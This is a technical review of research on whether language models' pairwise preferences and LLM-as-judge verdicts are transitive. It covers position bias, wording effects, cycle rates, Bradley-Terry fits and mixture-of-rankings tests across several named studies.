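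The number of repeats matters less here than in a test of a single triad. Chawla and colleagues' protocol doesn't give a value for this number, M, but each simulated pair has as many answers as the real one. Fewer repeats would increase the simulated deficits too, making the test less sensitive, but wouldn't by themselves cause a false positive. Averaging over 19,600 triads also lets the test detect a pattern that couldn't be seen in any one of them.

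A more serious concern is that Borda scores only approximate the underlying scores. An item's Borda score rises with its underlying score, but equal gaps between underlying scores can correspond to unequal gaps between Borda scores. Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for items whose underlying scores are close together. It is less reliable when a model almost always picks the same item from some pairs, as it might when comparing a very large city with a much smaller one. The simulations could then contain the wrong amount of noise.

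With all eight conditions combined, the researchers rejected the single-ranking account in "nearly all cases". But combining conditions could create a deficit, since a model might have a different consistent ranking under each wording. They therefore repeated the analysis within each condition, with new Borda scores, a new curve and new simulations.

The paper's main text reports p < 0.01 for every combination of model and task, while the appendix reports p ≤ 0.05 in every fixed condition, with most at 0.001. Even the appendix's more cautious claim is strong evidence, because chance alone would produce only about 11 results below 0.05 in the 224 tests (seven models, four tasks and eight conditions). The appendix table lists the size of the excess deficits in the fixed conditions but omits the p-values for the combined data, so a reader can't identify the exceptions implied by "nearly all".

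The excess varies widely. The table below gives the observed deficit minus the average simulated deficit, in percentage points, taking the median across the eight conditions.

| Model | City populations | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 3.9 |
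| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | 8.6 |

Every model departed further from a single noisy ranking on the moral dilemmas than on city populations. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess on populations is too small to matter in practice, and an imperfect approximation could easily account for it. Its excess on the moral dilemmas is among the largest, so greater overall consistency can't explain the small excess on populations.

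The labels may also have contributed to the cycles. Chawla and colleagues labelled the items with random letters, but their pseudocode draws two letters for each pair and reuses them for every wording and order. If a model favours certain letters, that preference would shift all its answers about a pair in the same direction, even within a fixed condition. Chawla and colleagues note that the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

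### Twenty trials per step in the value study

Ajayi and colleagues also ran 20 trials per comparison, ten in each order, in their experiment with seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, which produced 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of the seven steps over one alternative.

A curve failed if it dipped even once, which explains part of the low average pass rate of 59.5%. Each curve has six steps, so if each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of curves would pass.

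Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the 20 trials were not independent samples. For a model that answers directly, they amount to little more than one answer for each order of the options, repeated ten times. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to cause large drops. But if two neighbouring steps are both nearly tied with the alternative, a small difference in phrasing could put their results in the wrong order, and repeating the trials would reproduce the same dip. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps.

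The test also favours models whose choices don't change along the ladder. For example, a model that chooses the alternative at every step produces a flat curve, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6, whose reasoning version had the highest pass rate, also had notably flat average curves.

Ajayi and colleagues reject noise as the explanation for two reasons. First, models chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, but temperature zero would produce that pattern even for near-ties. Second, failures clustered by subject, whereas they argue that noise would be spread evenly. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. However, noise has more effect where options are close, and some subjects may contain more close options. The religion figure also comes from a single ladder, and the personal freedom figure from three.

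Their appendix defines two checks that would help, but the results tables include neither. One simulates new answers to see whether noise could explain a dip, and the other counts only drops between steps whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Both checks would still treat the 20 trials as independent, so they would need new answers sampled at a higher temperature.

### What rejecting a single ranking proves

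Strong stochastic transitivity holds if each option has one fixed score, the noise is independent between options, and the noise has the same distribution for every option. When strong stochastic transitivity fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

A model could have a single ranking but be more uncertain about some options than others. For example, its estimates of the populations of cities A and B might be fairly precise, and its estimate of C's vague. It might then choose A over B 98% of the time, B over C 51% and A over C 64%. These figures violate the strong condition by 34 percentage points, although they fit the ranking A, B, C. Something similar may occur in DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about populations, where Chawla and colleagues report that 13.8% of triads involving Denver violated the strong condition, against an average of 5.7% for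 the task. They interpret this as confusion between several rankings, but greater uncertainty about Denver would also produce extra violations.

Correlated noise is another possible explanation. In the Moral Machine task, the weight a model gives to youth might vary between answers. This would raise or lower the scores of two children together, so it would hardly affect a choice between them but would make choices between a child and an adult much less predictable. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish correlated noise from several rankings, the explanation they favour.

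A failure of the weak condition rules out any single ranking with symmetric noise, meaning noise that favours neither option in a pair, even if that noise is uneven or correlated. Under such a ranking, the option with the higher score wins at least half the time, so the more frequent answers cannot form a stable cycle. gpt-oss-20b's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman look like such a cycle. But Chawla and colleagues picked that triad as an illustration from 19,600 on the task, and their table of fixed conditions has no figures for the weak condition. A tester who finds a similar triad should collect new answers for its three pairs, since the original answers are the reason it stood out.

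## Testing whether order and wording explain the cycles

A cycle that survives repetition can still come from the way the tester asks the questions. In the extreme case, the model described earlier always picks the first option and so produces a cycle without any preference. If the tester asks each question in both orders and averages the results, every option wins once and loses once against each rival, so the cycle becomes three ties.

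### How a weaker position bias makes cycles

Most models have some preference between the options as well as a position bias. Suppose a model gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, adds 1.5 to whichever option comes first, and picks the higher total. Asked "B or A?", it picks B by 2.5 to 2. Asked "C or B?", it picks C by 1.5 to 1. Asked "C or A?", it picks A by 2 to 1.5. These answers form a cycle, even though the model has a ranking and the tester always listed the options in the same order: C, B, A. If the bonus were below 1, no order could produce a cycle.

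When the model judges each pair in both orders, its verdicts split on A and B and on B and C, while A beats C both times. The cycle is gone, but the result still violates a strict tie rule, which requires A and C to tie if A ties B and B ties C. A tester who swaps the order and then applies such a rule will report position bias as intransitivity.

Holding the order fixed doesn't remove position bias, because every pair still has a first option. Position bias may therefore explain part of the inconsistency that Chawla and colleagues found when they held wording and order fixed.

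A low cycle rate is no evidence that a judge is unbiased, because some biases make a judge more transitive. For example, a judge that always picks the longer text never cycles, because lengths form a ranking. This bias can be strong. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided comparisons before they equalized the lengths.

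### Repeat first, then change one feature

To test for a presentation effect, the tester repeats an identical prompt and measures how often the answer changes. The tester then keeps the same items but changes one feature of the prompt, such as their order, and measures this rate again. The presentation effect is only the amount by which the second rate exceeds the first.

The excess equals (p − q)², where p is the probability that the model picks A under the original prompt and q is the probability that it picks A under the changed one. Two answers to the original prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the changed prompt differ with probability 2q(1 − q). An answer to the original prompt differs from an answer to the changed one with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third gives the excess.

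A large effect can therefore produce only a small excess. If a new wording lowers the model's probability of choosing A from 60% to 40%, its answers to the two wordings differ 52% of the time, against a baseline of 48%. The excess is only four points, although the model's usual choice has reversed. Testers should measure the baseline under both prompts and compare the choice probabilities directly.

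Zarei and colleagues collected the data for such a test. Four judges compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, with four summaries of similar length for each article. The table shows how often a judge's choice changed when the summaries came before the article. The repeats cover 50 of the articles. The middle column leaves out comparisons the judge called ties.

| Judge | Same prompt repeated | Tie option added | Order swapped |
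|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 24.4% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 14.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 16.7% | 23.7% |

Adding a tie option changed GPT-5-mini's and GPT-OSS-120b's choices only slightly more often than repeating the prompt did. Swapping the order changed every judge's choices more often than repeating the prompt did, by 9 to 44 points.

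*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models on 100 pairs. Repeating the prompt never changed a verdict, but swapping the order within each pair changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

Rewording also matters across a wider range of models. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how consistent 25 judges are when the wording changes and when it stays the same. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with graded answers and by at most 0.057 on the others. The paper warns against drawing conclusions where a judge's agreement is already low without rewording, since it can't fall much further.

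### Making sure that only one feature changes

It is hard to change one feature of a prompt without changing others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges ten questions under two prompts that it treated as equivalent, with 20 trials each. The majority choice reversed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. But the second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the wording may not be the only cause. Some majorities could also have reversed by chance if the answers were nearly evenly split.

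If the first option is always labeled "A", a preference for that letter looks like a preference for the first position. Swapping the labels while keeping the options in place separates the two preferences.

Changing the answer format can change several things at once. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, which ranged from writing a short poem to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The models either replied freely, and another model identified their choice, or had to name one option in a fixed format. The choices were then converted into Bradley-Terry ratings, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

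Each task's rating stayed on the same side of zero in both formats, but some ratings changed by more than sampling error could explain. When replying freely, both models often refused to choose between harmful tasks, and they had more room to reason. Either could explain the changes. Changed ratings don't necessarily mean a changed ranking, and the experiment did not test for cycles.

### Order and cycles in older judges

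*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Xu and colleagues, is the most detailed work on position bias and cycles. Its judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are now old, so the rates it reports are mainly of historical interest. The judges compared three models' answers to each of 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Xu and colleagues asked about each pair of answers twice in each order, at temperature zero, and averaged the probabilities.

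Their first measure is the share of instructions on which the three preferences are inconsistent. They treat an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and apply a strict tie rule. An appendix reports the rates with ties excluded, so that they count only true cycles.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
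|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo appears far less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo only because of ties. Counting only cycles, it did worse than GPT-4-Turbo in two rows and better in the other two. Swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences on over 96% of instructions, so averaging the two orders left many of its preferences near one half.

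The second measure uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each choice probability from the other two. If a judge picks A over C 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The predicted odds for A over B are then 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 73%. The measure is the average distance between the predicted and observed probabilities, calculated as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike the first measure, it distinguishes a judge that narrowly misses transitivity from one that strongly violates it.

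On this scale, GPT-4-Turbo's deviation rose from 0.112 for models far apart to 0.143 for models close together, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's stayed near 0.26. The formula as printed averages the deviations over the calls instead of averaging the preferences first, so position bias can still inflate the result. It also reverses the sign of the score gap, which anyone reusing the formula would need to correct.

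To measure the effect of position bias, Xu and colleagues separated the instructions on which all three preferences stayed the same when the answers swapped places. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three models of similar quality, 217 instructions met this condition, and only one of its 68 violations was among them. The other 67 were among the remaining 588 instructions. The researchers conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, although the evidence for a second cause in this comparison is a single case.

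Averaging the judgments from both orders of each pair, instead of using one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations because it produced more ties.

When GPT-4-Turbo was prompted to reason first, the number of instructions with all three preferences unchanged by order rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. In all but one of the 47, swapping the order had changed at least one preference. After reasoning, a judge's probabilities are usually near 0 or 100%, so opposite verdicts in the two orders average to almost exactly 50%, and tiny differences may have decided those pairs. Giving the judge a checklist without asking it to reason left the number of cycles at 23.

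### Newer judges

Zarei and colleagues found that newer judges still have strong position bias. When forced to choose, they reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts after the two summaries were swapped. The position they favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came first, but for only 7% when the article came last. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

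Cycles were rare when swapping the order did not change the judges' verdicts. Across all eight combinations, the judges named the same winner in both orders for all three pairs in 2,032 of 6,400 triples. Of those triples, 13 (0.6%) were cycles. GPT-OSS-120b had the highest rate, at 6 of 352.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and four open models on school texts and student essays. They recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the two texts reversed the verdict, and found no cycles for any judge on either collection. In the usual violation of transitivity, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, as in the scoring example above. This pattern made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triads, and non-transitivity was more common in judges that reversed more verdicts.

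The direction of the position bias also changed with the material. When swapping the two texts reversed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text in 97% of cases on school texts and 3% on essays. Testers therefore can't use the bias measured on one task to correct the verdicts on another.

These results agree with the older ones, but neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

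### Estimating an error rate for each order

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) found little difference between the two orders. Li had six models compare every pair within five sets of 100 texts, including poems, slogans and strings of random words. If a model never made an error, subtracting each text's losses from its wins would give scores of 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Li measured how far the actual scores differed from this sequence, then simulated models with different error rates to find the closest match.

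Li first fitted one error rate for both orders, then separate rates for when the better text came first and when it came second. For GPT-4.1 mini on poems, the single rate was 13.0% and the separate rates were 15.5% and 10.0%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the single rate was 4.0% and the separate rates were 4.5% and 4.0%. In most cases the separate rates were close to the single one.

However, the method can miss even complete position bias. A model that always picks the first text has an error rate of 0% when the better text comes first and 100% when it comes second, but Li's search capped error rates at 50%. Qwen 2.5 picked the same position in both orders for every pair of random-word paragraphs, yet the method gave it nearly equal error rates of 40.5% and 40.0%, which suggest no position bias.

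The fitted error rates also predict too few reversals. If GPT-4.1 mini made independent errors 13% of the time in each order, its verdicts in the two orders would conflict for 23% of poem pairs. They conflicted for 39%, a figure that three separate runs reproduced to within 0.1 points. Errors concentrated among similar poems could explain some of the gap, as could position bias. The similar error rates in the two orders are therefore weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

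Li's prompt variants show that order effects depend on wording. Qwen's conflict rate on academic abstracts rose from 20% to 71% when Li asked in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash's conflict rate on poems fell from 48% to 24% when the prompt no longer said the texts were poems. The result of an order check under one wording may therefore not hold under another.

### Whether position only decides close calls

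If position only decides near-ties, the cycles it causes involve options of almost equal merit and do little harm. Brocai and Becker found some evidence that position works this way. On school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict after the two texts were swapped for 66% of the pairs with the closest human ratings and 96% of the pairs with ratings furthest apart.

Other evidence suggests that position can have a stronger effect. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models were more than 95% confident in both orders for about 75% of the pairs in which a swap reversed the verdict. But the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so confidence is a poor guide to the strength of a preference. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) gives more direct evidence, reporting that order can lead models to choose strictly inferior options. A tester can check for this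 by including some pairs in which one option is clearly better.

### What averaging can hide

Averaging over orders and wordings removes some presentation effects, but it can also remove real inconsistency. Suppose a model answers as follows under two wordings.

| Choice | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

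Under the first wording, the model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the second, it cycles in the opposite direction. Averages over the two wordings fit the ranking A, B, C and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the model doesn't show that ranking under either wording, and a user will see answers to only one of them.

Averaging over the two orders can also make a judge's preference look weaker than it is. In a Bradley-Terry model, suppose A's score exceeds B's by 1, so the judge would pick A 73% of the time without position bias. If position bias adds 3 to the score of whichever option comes first, the judge picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, close to indifference. *OSCAR* (2026) describes the same problem in models that estimate how sensitive each judge is to quality, and corrects it by estimating the position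 effect separately.

If the bonus differs between pairs, averaging can even make a model fail the strong condition. Suppose B also leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2, and the bonus of 3 applies only when A is compared with C. The averages are then 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 63% for A over C. The averages form no cycle, and the model has one ranking, but it fails the strong condition by ten percentage points.

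Reporting the results for each order and wording alongside the average is safer than reporting the average alone. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, lists order-sensitive pairs separately for this reason.

### How many cycles remain

Position bias is probably the main source of cycles when LLM judges compare answers of similar quality and see each pair in only one order. Among verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped, cycles are rare for both the older and the newer judges.

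These low rates overstate the role of order, because keeping only repeated verdicts also removes noise. The model in the earlier example, which follows its ranking 80% of the time and has no position bias, has a cycle rate of 16%. If the tester asks about each pair twice and keeps only triads in which all three pairs got the same answer both times, the rate falls to 5.5%.

A fair comparison applies the same filter to two repeats in the same order, and attributes to position bias only the additional fall when the order is swapped. Noise can explain very little of the fall for a judge such as GPT-4o-mini, which almost never changes its answer to an identical prompt, but it could explain much more for GPT-OSS-120b.

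The filter also discards triads of closely matched options, where a stable cycle may be most likely. To find such cycles, a tester can take the triads that cycled in the first round and ask about each pair again in both orders and several wordings. A cycle that returns in the same direction under every combination of order and wording is unlikely to come from either.

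## Telling several stable orders from a stable cycle

When a cycle survives repetition, swapping and rewording, two explanations remain. The model may have several transitive rankings and answer from a different one each time. Or it may compare pairs by a method that produces cycles even when applied consistently.

### How a fixed rule can cycle

Suppose a judge scores three answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity. In each pair, it picks the answer that scores higher on more criteria.

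| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The judge's scores and rule never change, so repeating the questions always reproduces the cycle. If the judge instead added up the scores with any fixed weights, each answer would have a single total and no cycle could form.

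May (1954) made this argument about people in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicting circular preferences when they choose by many criteria. Replacing the three criteria in the table with three voters turns the columns into the ballots A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B from Condorcet's paradox, and counting criteria becomes pairwise majority voting.

Results about voting therefore apply to this kind of judge. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, showed that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. Two criteria are enough to make X beat Y without affecting any other pair. The first ranks X first, Y second and the remaining options below them. The second ranks those remaining options in reverse order, followed by X and then Y. X beats Y on both criteria, and every other pair splits one to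 one. With enough criteria, a tester could explain any set of choices this way, so the explanation means little unless the tester names the criteria in advance.

Two criteria are enough to produce a cycle if the judge ignores small differences. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that the scores are imprecise. The employer picks the more intelligent applicant if their intelligence scores differ by more than one unit, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose A scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, B scores 3 and 4, and C scores 4 and 2. The employer picks A over B and B over C on experience, but C over A on intelligence.

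Tversky designed gambles to produce this pattern. Eight students, selected from 18 because their first choices suggested it, judged each pair 20 times. For six of them, the choices they made more often in each pair formed cycles, always in the predicted direction. One student explained that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that a reanalysis found only one of the violations statistically significant. But the standard test does not account for where the cycles occur or which way they run, both of which Tversky had predicted.

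Song and colleagues included these gambles in their tests of Llama models, which rarely violated weak stochastic transitivity. However, Tversky displayed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to see, whereas the Llama prompts stated it as a fraction or percentage. The models therefore had less reason to ignore a small difference in the chance of winning, but they might still ignore small differences in a vaguer quality such as clarity.

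### The limit on mixtures

A mixture of orders can produce a cycle, but only up to a certain strength. Consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking of the three options makes at least one of these statements true and at most two. If a model draws a ranking at random for each answer, the average number of true statements must also lie between one and two. This average equals the sum of the three choice probabilities, so

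1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

An equal mixture of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB favors A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These rates sum to 2, the highest total any mixture of orders can produce. If a model makes each of these choices 80% of the time, the sum is 2.4, which is too high to come from such a mixture.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the limit with a student who offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places at a time. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her preferences are transitive on any given day. A second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. She therefore picks C over A 30% of the time, and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. No mixture of transitive rankings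 can produce these choices, even though they look more orderly than the first adviser's. Someone who draws on transitive rankings and makes each of the first two choices 90% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

| Pattern | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Usual choices fit one ranking | Mixture possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, strengths 4, 2, 1 | 67% | 67% | 20% | 1.53 | Yes | Yes |
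| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.10 | Yes | No |
| Mild cycle | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.80 | No | Yes |
| Equal mixture of three orders | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.00 | No | Yes |
| Strong cycle | 80% | 80% | 80% | 2.40 | No | No |

Staying within the limit is weak evidence that a model has several orders. Every Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model stays within it, because each draw of noisy scores puts the options in some order. A judge that counts criteria but makes many mistakes could also produce the mild cycle in the table.

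A sum above 2 rules out a mixture, but it doesn't prove the method of comparison is non-transitive. The second adviser may have one ranking and make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Position bias can also push the sum above 2. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model gives C, B and A scores of 6, 3 and 0, and adds 4 to the score of whichever option is listed first. If the tester always lists the options alphabetically, the model picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and C over A 88%, for a sum of 2.34. The best evidence for a non-transitive method is a cycle whose sum stays above 2 in both listing orders and under several wordings.

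A tester needs more answers when the sum is only slightly above 2. If a model makes each choice in the cycle 80% of the time, about 25 answers per pair give an 80% chance of detecting that the sum exceeds 2, at the 5% significance level. If it makes each choice 70% of the time, the tester needs about 400 answers per pair for the same chance.

For up to five options, checking these limits for every triad is enough. With six or more, a set of probabilities can pass all of them and still not come from any mixture. For seven options, a tester can list all 5,040 possible rankings and use linear programming to look for shares that reproduce the 21 choice probabilities. The condition becomes much stricter as options are added. Song and colleagues report that two thirds of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit a mixture for three options, but only 5% do for five.

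### Fitting several orders

Having rejected a single order with independent noise, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture to their seven models' answers. They argue that a language model may resemble a parliament because it learns from millions of authors with incompatible values and then from many people's feedback. In their model, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))]

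For each answer, the language model draws order k with probability πₖ. It then flips a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, using that order's scores θ. The coin flip represents cases where a model declines to judge and says it is picking at random.

The fit allows up to five orders. Chawla and colleagues summarize how many a model uses with an effective number, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), which is 2 for two equally common orders and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. Asterisks in the table below mark fits that failed the researchers' own checks for reliable estimation.

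| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

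The effective number is 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations, although the earlier test had found more inconsistency in all of them than one order with independent noise allows. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives, which had an excess deficit of 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study. The coin flips can't account for the excess, since a single order with coin flips still satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Something other than several orders must be causing it.

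The highest values are also uncertain. Two are close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method recovered the true orders less accurately when there were five.

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the mixture predicts new choices. They split the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and predicted the answers in the fifth. In most combinations, the mixture did at least as well as a single order, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on populations and jokes. Their table doesn't fully support their claim that the mixture helps exactly where a model has several orders, because four models have an effective number well above 1 on populations, the same as on half-lives.

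The mixture predicts better than a single order, which is good evidence that a single order leaves something out. It is weaker evidence that the judgments come from a mixture, because the researchers didn't compare the mixture with a model that weighs several attributes or allows non-transitive choices.

### What the fitted orders look like

The Moral Machine results are the easiest to interpret as competing values. Human answers from the original experiment split into three orders. The most common, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women. The second, at 26%, protects law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B has a single order that resembles the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

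Gemma 3 12B's orders are harder to describe. In one of them, the model spares pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers. The model's overall ranking correlates at only 0.06 with Gemma 4's, although both models come from Google.

Overall rankings can also hide agreements and disagreements between models. Qwen 3.6 35B and gpt-oss-20b have similar overall rankings, but some of their component orders conflict. Some component orders of DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20b agree, even though the two models' overall rankings are dissimilar.

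Models can have several orders even on a factual question, where competing values can't explain them. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's orders, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third among the 50 cities, and the order with the greatest weight ranks it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B shows a similar split over Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. They suggest that a model with partial knowledge of half-lives switches between several wrong orders, while a model with almost no knowledge of them settles on one uninformative order.

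These orders are partly a product of the method, since pairwise frequencies don't determine which orders produced them. If a model chooses each option half the time in every pair, it may be alternating between ABC and CBA, drawing from all six rankings equally, or choosing at random in each pair. The fit distinguishes these possibilities only through its assumptions about the scores and the number of orders. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge having no independent confirmation of the orders, and propose looking for them in models' written reasoning or internal activity.

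A tester could also ask the model many times to rank all three options. A model that mixes ABC, BCA and CAB should return those rankings in roughly the fitted proportions and rarely return the other three.

### Testing for one order or any mixture

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the mixture explanation more directly. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off, on one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing. Each act violated one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. For example, a boy setting traps to kill stray cats violates physical care.

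They sorted the descriptions into six blocks by severity, one for each principle. Within each block, each model judged which situation was worse in all 21 pairs, in both presentation orders. Five models, six blocks and two orders make 60 choice sets.

The models had to answer "1" or "2", and the researchers read the probability of each number directly from the first token. This avoided sampling error but excluded Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide these probabilities.

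Wasson and colleagues ran three tests on each set. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, requires the more probable choices to form one ranking. The second requires the model to follow that ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. The third requires that some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce the probabilities. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

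| Model | One ranking | One ranking at 90% | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All sets | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

A 60% pass rate is far above chance, since only 0.24% of possible choice patterns among seven options are transitive. So the models' choices are clearly structured, even though many sets contain cycles.

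All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted a single ranking, so a mixture never accounted for choices that a single ranking could not. Another 24 sets, or 40%, fitted neither.

### Reversing the presentation order

Each set uses only one presentation order, so position bias may explain many of the failures. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, the ranking or the list of cyclic triads changed in 26 of 30 cases. The reversal changed whether the set fitted one ranking in eight cases and whether it fitted a mixture in five.

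The size of these changes differed greatly between models. In every block where GPT-5.2's or DeepSeek's choices fitted a ranking in both presentation orders, the two rankings disagreed on at most three of the 21 pairs. Llama, Gemini and Grok had five such blocks between them, and their rankings disagreed on 17 to 20 pairs. These three models mostly picked the same option number after the two situations swapped places. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from first to sixth. A ranking from one presentation order therefore shows very little about what these three models consider worse.

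In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had only one cyclic triad, which was the same for both models and in both orders. It consisted of a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. All four sets also failed the mixture test.

This is a good candidate for a stable cycle, but the evidence is incomplete. The mixture test covers all seven situations together, so the failure may come from other pairs, and the researchers used only one wording. A tester would need to add the three choice probabilities in each order and repeat the check with new wordings.

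### What averaging did

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. The averages for four of the five models, all but Llama, now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four models ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier human study. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 individual sets did.

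Averaging two sets of verdicts can make them fit a mixture of stable orders even when they don't fit one separately. If both sets already fit, their average will too, because the average of two mixtures is a mixture. Verdicts that reverse with the presentation order also average to around 50%, which is well within the limits for a mixture.

Averaging can create or remove a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two sets each fit a ranking but their average forms a cycle.

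| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Usual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | Cycle |

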